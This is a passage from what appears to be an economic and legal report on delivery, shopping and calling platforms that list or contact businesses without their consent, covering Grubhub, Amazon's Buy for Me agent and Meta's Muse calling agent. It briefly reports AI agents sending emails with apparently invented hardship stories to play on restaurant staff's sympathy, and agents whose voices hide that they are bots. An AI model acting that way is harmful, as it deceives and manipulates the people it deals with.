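Florida's consent rule may work as an opt-out rule run through a state agency. The act gives restaurants no right to sue, so they cannot speed up enforcement that way, and any penalty goes to the state. The legislature provided three full-time posts and about $310,000 in the first year to enforce the act statewide. It also barred cities and counties from regulating delivery platforms, so no Florida city can adopt rules like New York City's. A single state rule saves platforms the expense of following dozens of local ones, but it also makes the weakness of the state rule harder to fix. The chance to cure a violation is easier to defend for honest mistakes, such as a listing accidentally left up after a contract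 ends. Limiting each company to one cure, or allowing none for bulk listings, would have kept the protection for such mistakes.

Removal deadlines give restaurants an easy way out. A restaurant that loses $40 a month but can stop the loss by waiting ten days is out only about $13 in total, so it has no reason to pay a monthly fee instead. But a deadline cannot help an owner who does not know that a platform is responsible, and Grubhub's drivers allegedly posed as diners. Deadlines therefore work best alongside a rule requiring the restaurant's consent.

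None of these laws prohibits a platform from passing a removal request to its sales team, but they reduce the sales pressure indirectly by taking away what the salesperson has to offer. Where the listing is illegal and the restaurant can sue, an owner who gets a sales pitch can respond with a claim for damages. Florida's owners have less leverage because they can only report the platform.

### Compliance and its side effects

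The clearest evidence that consent laws change behaviour comes from Postmates, a delivery app. When California's bill became law, the company said it would have to sign up or remove 40,000 restaurants in the state, PMQ reported. Grubhub stopped listing California restaurants it had no agreement with, but continued the practice elsewhere. The law applied to every app from the same day, so neither company lost business to a rival by obeying it.

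The choice to "sign up or remove" may have had an effect that owners did not expect. Once free listings became illegal, a restaurant that had gained from one could keep those orders on the app only by signing a contract. A consent law thus eases the pressure to join on restaurants that the listings hurt, but gives those they helped a reason to join. That reason is ordinary commerce, because the platform is now charging for something the restaurant wants. A rise in sign-ups after a ban would therefore not show that the listings had been a nuisance.

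### Search advertisements

A consent law can leave a platform free to use a restaurant's name outside its own app. New York's rule covers listing and advertising "on a third-party food delivery platform", and a search engine is not one. A platform could buy an advertisement that appears when a diner searches for a particular pizzeria and links to a page listing only competing pizzerias. Illinois's ban on purchasing or using a merchant's name might cover this, though the act does not mention advertising.

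Restaurants that have signed can face the problem too. Their contracts may allow the app to outbid them for their own names, and they then pay commission on a diner who was looking for them.

In its *FTC Letter on Deceptive and Illegal Practices of Dominant Delivery App Corporations* (2021), the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group critical of large companies, asked the FTC to treat such conduct as illegal. The group accused Grubhub of placing itself between restaurants and their customers with deceptive websites, manipulated search advertising and phone numbers that only seemed to be the restaurant's. It said Grubhub began buying web addresses for this purpose around 2011. When the FTC sued Grubhub three years after the letter, it described the search advertisements as part of the harm but did not bring a separate count over them.

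*An Act Relating to Commercial Law* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), a bill numbered H 7846, would bar a delivery service from bidding on or displaying an advertisement that uses a merchant's name, or placing an order button beside it, without the merchant's express agreement. The rule would apply on search engines, maps and voice-activated services, and would protect shops as well as restaurants. A merchant could sue for its actual damages or $5,000, whichever is greater, and the state could collect up to $1,000 a day for each violation.

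*Oppose H 7846* (White, 2026), written for the Rhode Island Retail Federation, whose members include DoorDash, argues that the bill's wording is too broad and could stop people finding local businesses through searches and maps. Most of that fear seems misplaced, because the ban applies to delivery services, not search engines. But the bill defines a delivery service as any outside company that "facilitates delivery or online ordering", which might include a search engine with its own order button. A narrower definition would answer the objection and still require delivery services to get a restaurant's agreement.

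The bill has not become law. On March 12, 2026, a House committee recommended holding it for further study (LegiList, *HB 7846*, 2026), and on March 24 a Senate committee recommended the same for the matching bill (LegiList, *SB 2781*, 2026). LegiList shows no later action on either.

These laws also leave a gap for software that orders food without running a delivery app. Florida's act exempts services that do not post a restaurant's menu, logo or prices, so it would not cover an AI agent that phones in an order. Illinois's law covers only companies that provide delivery. New York's definition is wider and includes any internet service that arranges the sale of a restaurant's food for same-day pickup or delivery, but the ban applies only to platforms where a diner can view the food and place an order. The drafters probably never considered whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as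 viewing.

### Reservations and AI booking apps

Legislators have begun to apply the same idea to restaurant reservations. In 2024 New York passed a law against services that offer reservations without the restaurant's agreement. The law mainly targeted resellers who use bots to book scarce tables and sell them to diners. Two years later, AI agents were booking some of the same tables for their users, and it was unclear whether the law covered them. *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026), an article on the New York news site Hell Gate, discusses this question.

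The argument for applying these laws to AI booking apps is that they arrange tables at restaurants that have not agreed to it. As with resellers, the restaurant may not know who is coming, and other diners may be unable to get a table. The argument against is that an agent booking one table for one person resells nothing. It does the job of a concierge or a friend, and a rule broad enough to cover it might cover them too. The case for exempting the agent is stronger when it books in the diner's own name and weaker when the app collects tables first and finds diners for them later.

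The reservations chapter of Rhode Island's H 7846 would ban services from offering a restaurant's tables without a contract with the restaurant, but would exempt anyone a customer has appointed to book on their behalf. To qualify, the booking must be personal, non-transferable and free to the customer. Whoever makes it must also share the customer's contact details, let the restaurant confirm with the customer, and honour the restaurant's request to opt out of future bookings.

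White called the ban a sweeping restriction on popular tools, but it would not affect booking platforms that restaurants have joined. The conditions address several of restaurateurs' complaints about agents. A restaurant with a diner's phone number can check that a party of two has not booked for five, and an owner who dislikes bookings by agents can refuse them. The requirement that booking be free is less clear, because an app that charges a monthly subscription but nothing per table could argue that its bookings are free.

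The exemption's conditions would do little about an agent that searches constantly. In August 2026 Resy enforced its own rules by banning an entrepreneur whose AI agent had looked for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a Manhattan steakhouse, "hundreds of times every hour of the day", Jackson reported. An agent like that could meet every condition of the exemption, including booking a personal, non-transferable table and handing over its user's phone number. Its searches burden Resy's servers and the diners who look less often, but the exemption doesn't limit how often it can search.

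## Amazon's listing of independent shops through an AI buying agent

Legislators wrote the state consent laws mainly for restaurants, and a shop that sells stickers or children's clothes online has little comparable protection. In 2025 Amazon began offering such shops' goods to its own customers without asking the shops. An AI agent places the customers' orders, as Grubhub's drivers did with restaurants that had never agreed to the arrangement.

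### From a shop's website to an Amazon order

Amazon introduced Shop Direct in February 2025, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon expands Shop Direct with three new partners* (2026). Shop Direct shows shoppers goods that Amazon does not sell, with a link to the shop that does. Some of those listings have a Buy for Me button, which Amazon has been testing since April 2025. When a shopper clicks it, Amazon's agent makes the purchase.

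Amazon builds a listing by copying information from the public pages of the shop's website, and refreshes it regularly. According to Amazon's guidance for merchants, which Morton quotes in *Amazon's "Buy For Me" Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*, shops control the prices and images, but Amazon may modify titles and descriptions. The listing appears in Amazon's search results and in Rufus, its AI shopping assistant, with the shop's name and a "Shop Direct" label.

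A shopper who taps Buy for Me confirms the address, shipping charge, tax and card on Amazon's usual checkout page. The agent, which ran on Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude at launch, then completes the checkout on the shop's website with the shopper's details. The shop ships the goods and handles returns and complaints. Amazon explained in March 2026 that the shop receives the shopper's real name and postal address, but that the email address is one Amazon creates for the order, ending in @buyforme.amazon. Amazon forwards messages in both directions and may reduce duplicate promotional emails, according to the guidance in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Scrapes Listings, Places Orders on Indie Seller Stores*.

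### What shop owners reported

Angie Chua founded Bobo Design Studio, a stationery brand in Palm Springs, California, in 2016 and chose not to sell on Amazon. In late December 2025 she noticed a run of orders from @buyforme.amazon addresses, many for goods that were out of stock or no longer sold, according to Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that 'Buy For Me' is featuring their products* (2026). She cancelled several and refunded the buyers. Amazon's listing for one of her vinyl stickers showed a pair of trousers, which her shop has never sold.

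After Chua's video about this spread on Instagram, more than 180 businesses told her that Amazon had listed their products too, according to a CNBC story summarised in Bizcommunity's *Online retailers push back against Amazon's Shop Direct*. By March 2026 Amazon counted more than 400,000 merchants in Shop Direct, so fewer than one in 2,000 had complained to Chua. But many owners had no way of knowing that Amazon had listed them. Amanda Stewart, who runs the children's clothing shop Mochi Kids, had received Buy for Me orders since November and shipped some of them. She found her catalogue of 4,000 products on Amazon only after the video prompted her to search.

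Sarah Burzio, who owns the stationery shop Hitchcock Paper in Virginia, noticed the odd email addresses but was not worried at first. "We were getting customers," she says in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026). Then buyers began to complain that what they received did not match the listing. The shop had received dozens of orders for a stress ball it does not sell, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026). Other shops said that a customer had ordered one item on Amazon and the shop had received an order for a different or cheaper one, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon's Shop Direct Expansion Catches Sellers Off Guard*. When this happens, a shop can correctly fill the order it receives and still have an unhappy customer.

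A listing can also do damage without producing any orders. Many small brands forbid the shops that stock their goods from selling them on Amazon. One such brand found its products there under Mochi Kids' name, and Stewart had to persuade it that she had not broken its terms. Sammy Gorin, a New York artist, keeps her wholesale prices in a password-protected part of her website, but she bought one of her own wholesale products through Buy for Me. Wholesale orders are exempt from sales tax, so she could owe tax if ordinary shoppers did the same. Her retail customers could also see how much less her stockists pay. Amazon says it uses public information. The page may have been reachable without the password, though Gorin had not intended that.

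The masked email address made extra work for some owners. One anonymous merchant whom Morton quotes had eight Buy for Me orders in a month, and half of the buyers phoned to ask for tracking details, apparently because the shop's shipping emails had not reached them. Another reported that buyers had disputed 28% of the card payments, but that was only three or four disputes on a dozen or so orders, too few to give a reliable rate. Brayan Montes-Tarazas, a Denver artist, was paid for his sales but objected that the buyers never saw his website or had the chance to join his mailing list, according to WRTV's *Small business owners say Amazon is selling their products without permission*.

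eCommerce Badassery's *Amazon Doubling Down on Shop Direct & Buy for Me Programs*, by the retail consultant Jessica Totillo Coster, describes a shop owner who had no trouble. She had 38 orders between October and January, all with accurate listings, and was pleased to reach people who might not have found her otherwise.

### Project Starfish and the scale of the programme

Critics often connect Buy for Me with Project Starfish, an internal Amazon plan to become "the ultimate source of product information for all products worldwide". Business Insider revealed the plan after obtaining company documents. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for independent businesses, reports that Amazon planned to copy the catalogues of up to 200,000 businesses in 2025 and expected the project to generate $7.5 billion in sales that year.

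A summary by the software firm Seller Labs, which EcommerceBytes reproduces, says Amazon expected the $7.5 billion to come from better product data, which would lead more shoppers to complete a purchase. Most of those purchases would presumably be of goods already on Amazon, where it earns its usual margin or fees. This is more plausible than the common reading of the figure as a target for selling other shops' goods, since Amazon says it takes no commission on Buy for Me orders. Under either reading, the figure is the value of goods sold, and Amazon would keep only part of it. ILSR calls Buy for Me a component of Starfish, while Amazon's public replies to the shops did not mention the project.

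Buy for Me covered about 65,000 products at launch and more than 500,000 by November 2025. In March 2026 Amazon said Shop Direct had over 100 million products, with tens of millions available through Buy for Me. That same day, it first let merchants connect their catalogues through outside data services. Some brands had already asked to take part, but the great majority of the 400,000 merchants must have been listed because Amazon had copied their websites.

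### Amazon's reply

Amazon gave several news outlets the same statement, saying that both programmes were tests that helped shoppers find products Amazon does not sell and helped businesses "reach new customers and drive incremental sales". It said that feedback had been positive, and that any business could opt out at any time by emailing a published address and would be removed promptly. Amazon also says that it checks stock and prices, does not generate AI images of a brand's products, and does not use Buy for Me transactions to decide what its own store should stock or charge. That last promise covers purchases but not what Amazon could learn from a shop's catalogue.

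The claim about removal largely holds up. Amazon took down Chua's listings within a few days, although she said fragments with jumbled titles remained and might draw searches away from her own site. One shop owner quoted by Artisans Coop got a reply to the opt-out email but was angry at having to send it. The word "test" was harder to defend by March, when Amazon opened Shop Direct to all its American customers.

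It is uncertain whether these sales are new or would have happened without the listings. Amazon acknowledged in Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) that it cannot see whether a shopper it sends to another website buys anything there. Amanda Doerr, the Amazon vice president in charge of the programme, told Retail Brew that customers appreciate the programme when they are looking for a specific brand, and those customers are the most likely to have found the brand's own website anyway. However, a shopper who searches Amazon for a brand and finds nothing may buy a substitute there instead. The shop would not know it had lost the sale, which a listing would have saved.

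### Who pays for opt-out

At launch, Amazon wrote that brands "have the choice if they want to participate". In practice, owners can make that choice only after they discover the listing. EcomCrew and ILSR advise owners to search Amazon for their brand and products, take screenshots, email the opt-out address, keep the correspondence and check back regularly.

Suppose an owner spends half an hour tracing the strange orders, half an hour on the screenshots and the email, 45 minutes cancelling orders and refunding buyers, and 15 minutes reassuring a supplier. Checking that nothing has reappeared takes another ten minutes a month for six months. The total is three hours, or $90 at $30 an hour. If a tenth of the 400,000 merchants objected, they would spend 120,000 hours, worth $3.6 million. This excludes the time of owners who searched and found nothing.

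Amazon could have emailed every shop first at almost no cost. But most owners ignore unexpected emails, so an opt-in programme would have left out their products, which would have hurt Amazon and some of those shops. If a listing earned each of the other 360,000 merchants $2 a month, their combined gain would exceed the objectors' $3.6 million after five months. Nobody outside Amazon knows whether the average is $2, $20 or negative.

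This is a good argument for listing shops that stay silent, but it does not justify failing to tell them. Amazon could have sent each shop a link to its listing and a button to remove it. That would have saved objectors most of the three hours, and the silent shops would have stayed listed. Amazon would have lost only the shops that chose to leave once they knew, so most of what it gained by not telling them was listings that their owners did not want.

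### Tolerated cost or pressure to join

The wrong photographs and sold-out goods look like side effects that Amazon had no reason to want, since they disappointed its own customers as well as the shops. But Amazon evidently expected some shops to object, because it had already published an opt-out address when the complaints began. It went ahead anyway and tolerated the burden of opting out that this put on shops, for the sake of a wider selection.

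The burden pressures shops to join only if joining reduces it, as it has since March 2026. A shop that connects its catalogue supplies its own prices, stock levels and descriptions, which should prevent most of the errors. Amazon benefits too. Doerr told Modern Retail that these feeds provide complete data directly, "rather than having to go source that ourselves" from public web pages. In return, merchants grant Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use and adapt their catalogue data, according to *Amazon's Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* (Thompson, 2026), an article on a cryptocurrency news site.

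This pressure is weak, because a shop can also end the errors by leaving. If leaving costs $90 once, or $7.50 a month over the first year, no shop would give up much more than that to escape the errors. The pressure is stronger on a shop that likes the exposure. EcommerceBytes found that opting out appears to remove a shop from both programmes, so an owner cannot keep the links and refuse the agent's orders. To keep the links and avoid the errors, the owner has to hand over the catalogue.

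There is no good evidence that Amazon uses the listings to recruit sellers for its main marketplace, where they would pay fees. None of the owners quoted in the January coverage described a sales pitch after asking to leave. Coster heard that some merchants had been "given the runaround" because they had no Amazon seller account. Faster removal for merchants with accounts would be a sign of pressure to open one. But the report is second-hand, and a support desk set up to serve sellers could cause the same delay by accident.

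Shop Direct is free to merchants, but Amazon may start charging later. Doerr declined to discuss plans to make money from it. The owner with 38 trouble-free orders suspected it would not stay free, and Coster worries that shops will come to depend on the traffic before Amazon sets a price. Grubhub's marketing plan described much the same idea, getting restaurants "hooked" on extra orders before negotiating, though no comparable Amazon document has surfaced. If Amazon did charge, shops that valued the new customers would be paying for a service. Only shops paying to get back buyers they used to reach directly would have a grievance.

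### What Amazon does differently from Grubhub

Although their arrangements otherwise differ, both companies listed businesses without asking them, because shoppers choose the service with the widest selection. Both also made errors that customers blamed on the businesses.

| | Grubhub's non-partnered listings | Amazon's Buy for Me |
|---|---|---|
| Who places the order | A driver, by phone or online | An AI agent, on the shop's website |
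| How the business gets paid | Grubhub's card, which sometimes failed | The customer's own card |
| Who delivers | Grubhub's driver | The shop |
| Can the business tell who sent the order? | Often not; drivers allegedly posed as diners | Yes, from the email address |
| Commission if the business joins | 15–20%, plus a charge for delivery | None reported |
| Requests for removal | Went to the sales team; some took years | Go to an email address; days in Chua's case |

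No driver collects these orders, so shops avoid the worst of the costs that Grubhub imposed on restaurants, which could cook a meal and then find that nobody could pay for it. Shops also send the parcels themselves, so they can check an order and decline it. Shop software can identify Amazon's orders by the address and cancel them automatically, and some owners have set it to do so.

Amazon has less reason than Grubhub to make staying out unpleasant for shops, because it earns no commission on Buy for Me orders whether a shop joins or not. Grubhub earned roughly $1 to $4.50 more on an order once a restaurant signed, so it had a reason to pursue every unsigned restaurant. Amazon gains when shoppers start their search on its site because everything is there, so it profits mainly from access to shops that never join. Rufus would not be very useful "if it was only just focused in one store",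 Doerr told Retail Brew.

### A consent law for every marketplace

ILSR wants states and cities to extend to all independent businesses the kind of protection that several states have given restaurants, by prohibiting marketplace platforms from listing a business, its products or its intellectual property without the owner's explicit permission. It argues that the financial, reputational and logistical harms are nearly identical to those that led to the restaurant laws. Illinois's law already protects shops, but it would probably not cover Buy for Me, because the shop makes the delivery.

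Amazon's treatment of other companies' agents gives the proposal some rhetorical force. Amazon has said that outside shopping agents should "respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Amazon is suing the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, and that it banned Meta's Muse in September 2026, while the shop-software company Shopify welcomed Muse. Unlike a stationery shop, Amazon has the engineers and lawyers to enforce its refusal.

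The harder problem is defining a listing, because a ban on listing products without permission, if read literally, could also cover search engines, price-comparison sites and resellers. A restaurant's food reaches diners through relatively few kinds of service, but shops' products appear all over the web. A search engine that shows a shop's sticker with a price and a link does much the same thing as Shop Direct, which is why Modern Retail compared Shop Direct to Google. Price-comparison sites do this too. Anyone who buys a sticker and resells it online also lists it, and trademark law generally allows such resale.

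A narrower law could require platforms to get a shop's permission before taking orders that the shop must fill. That would stop Buy for Me but still allow links, and it would end the orders for sold-out goods, the refunds and the masked addresses. It would not have prevented the trousers photograph or the misunderstanding between Mochi Kids and its supplier, because these came from the listing. Requiring platforms to notify shops, with a short deadline for removing listings, would solve most of the remaining problems.

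ILSR also suggests that a law could forbid companies that host small shops' websites, such as Shopify and Squarespace, from letting AI agents in. This goes too far, since some owners want the orders. Requiring hosts to block agents unless the owner allows them would protect the owners who object and let the others sell through agents.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

ILSR urged owners to complain to their state attorneys general, as Leeann Fox, who owns a greenhouse and supply business, had done in Washington State. Chua consulted an intellectual property lawyer, and a lawyer looked for other affected merchants. By early December 2026, no lawsuit by the shops or marketplace consent bill like the one ILSR proposed appears to have followed. A lawsuit would cost a shop more than the roughly $90 it lost, and outside the restaurant laws few statutes offer a fixed sum that would make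 up the difference.

Amazon has expanded the programme. Thompson reports that merchants can now connect their catalogues themselves through a free online workspace, and that Shop Direct shows hundreds of millions of products from other stores. In November, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post as *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents* described an internal plan called World Product Graph. Amazon would gather data on virtually every item for sale in the world, and it aimed to announce the plan in October 2027. Amazon replied that old drafts often give an incomplete picture and that a brainstorming document does not necessarily reflect its current plans.

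According to the document, some brands would send Amazon their data continuously, and Coca-Cola and Bayer had already signed up. Amazon would collect the rest by crawling other retailers' websites. Reuters could not determine whether Amazon would ask those retailers' permission in every case.

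## Agents that phone, write and book on a customer's behalf

Amazon's buying agent uses a shop's checkout page, and the owner may not notice the agent until an order goes wrong. An agent that phones takes up an employee's time even when it makes no mistakes. Google had placed such calls through its search engine and maps for years, but in November 2026 calling became a feature that Americans could buy by the month. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Meta opened calling to every paying Muse user in the United States, after a limited test that began in September.

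### Who pays the deployer and who answers the phone

Meta charges Muse subscribers at least $20 a month, or $100 for heavier use, and Muse can make phone calls for them. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) lists scheduling appointments, making reservations and waiting on hold as tasks it can handle. Restaurants, insurers, cable companies and other businesses that receive these calls pay the staff who answer them, while Meta collects the subscription fee.

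Google's equivalent, Call for Me, runs on its Gemini model and works only for American owners of eligible Pixel phones, so Google earns its money when the customer buys the phone. The startup Instinct offers calls through a service called Concierge, and Anthropic's Claude can make calls through outside services such as AgentPhone.

Google's agent calls from the customer's own number, and the customer can follow a live transcript and take over the call. The restaurant can therefore call the customer back about a mistake, such as a table for five booked for a party of two. But it cannot keep the agent out by blocking a number, because each customer's calls come from a different one.

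xAI's Grok Bot can phone private individuals as well as businesses, but only individuals who have consented. Opt-in calling is therefore workable, although the law on automated calls may have had more to do with xAI's choice than courtesy did. Google is exploring whether Gemini could ring a customer's friends and family to pass on a message or ask them something. Someone who takes such a call also gets a demonstration of the product, and might sign up because it worked well, which is ordinary advertising. If the same person signed up so that software could deal with the calls from other people's software, that would be pressure to join.

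The agent that Dave Strauss argued with on the phone at Bouchon Racine in London probably belonged to a company other than Meta, unless Meta turned on calling in Britain within days of launching Muse there. On November 13, Muse could phone only American businesses, and only for American subscribers. Meta launched Muse in Britain on November 24, according to Business Quarter, through mobile apps, a website and WhatsApp. Faisal's account of the British version mentions connectors and websites but not calls.

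### What it costs to answer

Nobody has published how many agent calls a typical restaurant gets, so these figures are illustrative. If a restaurant gets 20 three-minute calls a day from agents of all kinds and pays the person who answers $20 an hour, the calls take an hour a day. They cost the restaurant $1 each, or $20 a day and about $600 a month.

The $600 overstates the external cost if some of the diners would have phoned anyway. If 12 of the 20 calls replaced calls that diners would have made themselves, the agents added only the other eight, which cost $240 a month.

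The three minutes may be too short. Restaurant Online's *Drake & Morgan extends partnership with hospitality AI specialist HeyGuest* (2026) reports that a British bar and restaurant group used an AI system to handle more than 21,000 conversations with guests in a year, freeing more than 2,600 hours of staff time, or nearly seven and a half minutes per conversation. At that length, the 20 calls a day would cost almost $1,500 a month. The seller and its client both have reason to overestimate the time saved, so the true length is probably between the two figures.

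Judging by the same figures, 20 agent calls a day seems like a lot. The system handled about 58 conversations a day for the whole Drake & Morgan group, including those with human guests. A restaurant that gets two agent calls a day loses $60 a month, which an owner might complain about but would be unlikely to pay to prevent.

The burden of a call also depends on the time of day. A three-minute call at four in the afternoon may be no burden if the person at the desk has little else to do, but at eight on a Saturday evening it keeps guests waiting at the door. A deployer could easily make its non-urgent calls in quiet hours, because the software can call at any time and most diners do not need an answer within the hour.

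If each call takes $1 of other people's time, a subscriber who has Muse make 20 calls a month pays Meta $20 and uses $20 of other people's time. If the limit of 20 calls a day that Kowalski reported is per subscriber, someone who reached it every day would make 600 calls a month and cost the businesses about $600, which is 30 times the price of the basic subscription and six times that of the more expensive one. Hardly anybody will do this, but a flat subscription gives customers no reason to have the agent call three restaurants instead of ten.

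Some of the businesses that Muse phones have less reason to complain. A cable company has a contract with the subscriber, and it decides how many staff to employ and therefore how long callers wait. Long waits save the company money on staff but take up customers' time, and some customers give up. An agent can wait in the customer's place, so the company has to deal with calls that the queue used to discourage. Its costs rise, but mostly because it now provides help that it already owed, whereas a restaurant owes nothing to a stranger who wants to know whether it has a table on Friday.

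### Bookings that would not have come otherwise

A restaurant with empty tables can profit from agents' calls. Suppose two diners spend $80 and the restaurant keeps 30% of that, or $24, after paying for food and wages. Since a call costs $1, the restaurant profits if more than one call in 24 fills a table that would have stayed empty.

Agents could plausibly manage that. Staff miss calls during a busy service. A diner who gets no answer may ring the next place on the list, but an agent can try again the following afternoon. An agent can also phone for people who find it hard, such as visitors who don't speak the language. Companies that sell answering systems to restaurants make a similar case about missed calls. David Charlton, managing director of HeyGuest, which Drake & Morgan uses, says in Restaurant Online's *HeyGuest partners with OpenTable* (2026) that every enquiry is an opportunity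 and that busy teams can't always respond.

Diners are willing to use AI to decide where to eat. In a survey of more than 5,000 British consumers for Zonal, which sells technology to pubs and restaurants, 19% used AI tools to plan visits and another 50% were considering it (Gover, 2026, *Almost one in five consumers use AI to plan pub, bar*). But the survey covered research with tools such as ChatGPT and search summaries. It does not show that anyone went out more often, and a diner who would have gone out anyway is not a gain for restaurants as a group.

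Agents are hard to refuse partly because answering them can benefit each restaurant while leaving restaurants as a group worse off. Suppose an agent calls ten restaurants for a couple who would have eaten out anyway, and each restaurant spends $1 answering. One earns $24 that a competitor would otherwise have earned, so the group gains no revenue and loses the $10 spent on the calls. Yet each restaurant has a good reason to answer, because its $1 buys a one-in-ten chance of $24, worth $2.40 on average. A restaurant that hangs up saves $1 but gives up its chance of the booking to the other nine.

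### Restaurants that are already full

When a restaurant would fill every table anyway, an agent's booking only replaces another diner's, so the restaurant spends time on the call and gains little. Most of the restaurateurs who have complained to reporters are in this position. Bouchon Racine, for example, had recently won an award as UK restaurant of the year when the agent called.

At such places diners compete for tables, and agents change who gets them. Barmann describes a one-night event by the New York pizza maker Anthony Mangieri at the San Francisco restaurant A16. One diner had a table for two in the online checkout, and "within two seconds, everything was gone". Nobody has shown that software took the tables, and a famous cook's one-night event would sell out quickly even if only humans were booking.

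Resy has better evidence because it can see what its users' accounts do. According to Faisal, sources there told reporters that the company had banned several accounts for using bots to book 4 Charles Prime Rib in Manhattan. The entrepreneur whom Resy banned in August had an agent that checked for a table there hundreds of times an hour. Even 200 checks an hour is 4,800 a day. Jackson points out that a diner would probably need a premium AI subscription to search that much, so the deployer's own computing costs limit this behaviour somewhat. They do little to limit phone calls, since a dozen three-minute conversations use far less of the service than a constant search.

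Cancellations may cost these restaurants more than calls do. Amanda Signorelli of Golden Steer told Grub Street that AI bookings are the most likely to fall through, though Barmann doesn't relay a reason. Perhaps agents make it as easy to hold tables at three restaurants as at one, and diners then choose on the night. On the figures above, a table for two that cancels too late to refill costs the restaurant $24, as much as answering 24 calls. Twenty-five such cancellations a month would double the $600. Kimberley Coke, the concierge, thinks nothing is worse for a restaurant than empty tables in December, when it counts on being full.

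Some of these bookings may be mistakes that supervision would prevent. According to Business Quarter, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority expects companies that deploy agents to explain what the agents cannot do and to let customers control how much the agents do alone. A diner who has to approve each booking is less likely to make three by mistake. The rule would mainly protect diners, but restaurants would benefit too.

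Agents and chatbots that write can also make honest messages harder to believe. Ashwin Deshmukh, co-owner of the Manhattan bistro Jean's, complained to Grub Street of "AI emails trying to pick at our empathy", such as a request to move a table for six because somebody is dying. Staff used to give such messages some weight, because most people would be ashamed to invent one and would need a few minutes to write it. If software can produce a moving story for any request, staff have less reason to believe these messages. This most hurts diners whose relative really is dying, and they may never have used an agent.

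"If I could get rid of online booking, I would," Strauss said. Jeremy King, another owner, who is giving people who phone a better chance of a prime table, said he was happy to embrace new technology but that restaurants would have to manage without it if it "conspires against us". So far, the burden has made these two want to leave the systems that agents use, which is the opposite of the pressure to join described earlier.

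Giving the best tables to people who phone may not protect restaurants much, though, because diners with a calling agent will have it phone. King's staff would then spend three minutes talking to software that used to fill in a form at almost no cost to the restaurant. They could refuse to deal with agents, but they would first have to recognise them, and the bot that rang Strauss sounded human enough that he had to ask whether it was a bot.

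### Companies that can keep agents out

Larger companies have had more success in refusing agents. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) excerpts an October article in *The Verge* reporting that well-known websites had blocked Muse, Grok, Instinct and OpenAI's personal agents, Dots. Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Users also reported that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents.

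Meta responded that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer it acts for (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents*, The Verge). How true this is depends on the business. A traveller who needs Delta's morning flight will book it personally if the agent fails, so Delta loses nothing. A diner whose agent cannot reach one Italian restaurant will probably eat at another. Meta's warning therefore applies most to small businesses with close competitors nearby, which are also the least able to block agents.

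The blocks have put pressure on Meta instead, because an agent that cannot use the most popular shops is worth less to its subscribers. After Amazon shut Muse out, Meta made deals with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let Muse shop on their sites. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licence. Yelp therefore charges the deployer, whereas Grubhub sought commission from the restaurants it had listed. Neely writes that the blocks could be a negotiating posture, in which case Yelp's rule is "a price list, not a principle", or the web could be starting to split into sites that admit agents and sites that do not. Neely concludes that nobody knows yet.

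Blocking agents also does harm. Neely notes that some websites shut agents out by accident because their defences against fraud and mass copying of data cannot distinguish a shopper's assistant from an attacker. As sites add more tests to check that visitors are human, people who have never used an agent spend more time passing them.

An agent that can phone can get around a blocked website. If Delta stops Muse from buying a ticket online, a subscriber could ask Muse to call the airline instead. An employee would then have to handle the booking, which would cost Delta far more than a page view. None of the reports describes Meta using calls for this purpose, but the effect would not depend on Meta intending it. A company that expects calls from the agents its website blocks has a reason to offer them something better than a blocked website or a phone call.

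### From a ringing phone to a signed agreement

That something is a connector. The table compares the three ways an agent can make a restaurant booking, using the $1 call from the illustration.

| Route | Staff time for a booking that goes well | How the business can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Almost none | By not agreeing to it |
| Website | Almost none | By blocking agents, if it has the software |
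| Phone call | About three minutes, or $1 | By hanging up, or asking the deployer to stop |

Connectors also benefit the deployer, because calls are slow, the agent can mishear, and the deployer pays to run the conversation. Meta would therefore want restaurants to use connectors even if it didn't care how many calls they received, so its enthusiasm for connectors isn't evidence that it plans to wear restaurants down with calls.

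The burden of calls still gives a restaurant a reason to accept a connector. Suppose that eight of the 20 daily calls come from a single deployer, and that a connector would stop six of those eight because they are only to book a table. The connector would spare the restaurant 180 calls, or $180, a month. By the joining condition, the restaurant would accept a connector that left it up to $180 a month worse off in other ways, such as through a fee, weaker contact with its diners or the work of keeping the connection running.

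Connectors may turn out to be free, in which case the restaurant keeps most of the benefit. Faisal and Slashdot name the companies that have made deals with Meta but give no terms, so it is unclear who pays whom, if anyone. A large retailer that can block Muse has the bargaining power to demand payment, but a café does not and would probably have to accept Meta's standard terms.

Most restaurants would get a connector through a booking platform such as OpenTable rather than build one themselves. OpenTable is one of Muse's partners in Britain and earns its money from restaurants, so a restaurant that joined to stop the calls would be paying OpenTable. Meta would profit directly only if it got a share of that payment, and no report mentions one. It would still gain indirectly, because Muse could easily book one more restaurant.

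Joining would not necessarily end the restaurant's trouble. The tables that were gone within seconds at A16 were on OpenTable, as were those at the San Francisco restaurant where Barmann tried to book. Being on a platform that agents can reach may increase the burden on a restaurant with scarce tables, which is why Strauss would rather leave. A half-empty restaurant that wants the bookings would benefit from the connector even if no agent ever called. Pressure to join should therefore work best on restaurants in between, busy enough to resent the calls but not busy enough to do without the diners the agents call for.

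A deployer may also be able to sign up businesses without each one deciding to join. Shopify has opened its network of storefronts to AI agents, and according to Neely, Google enrolled Shopify merchants in agent checkout automatically. It is unclear from Business Quarter's account of the OpenTable partnership whether a restaurant on the platform can decline bookings from Muse. A deployer that can reach thousands of businesses through one agreement with their platform has little need to wear them down one at a time. These businesses avoid the calls, but they have had no more say in joining than the restaurants that Grubhub listed.

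### AI receptionists and Meta's agent for small businesses

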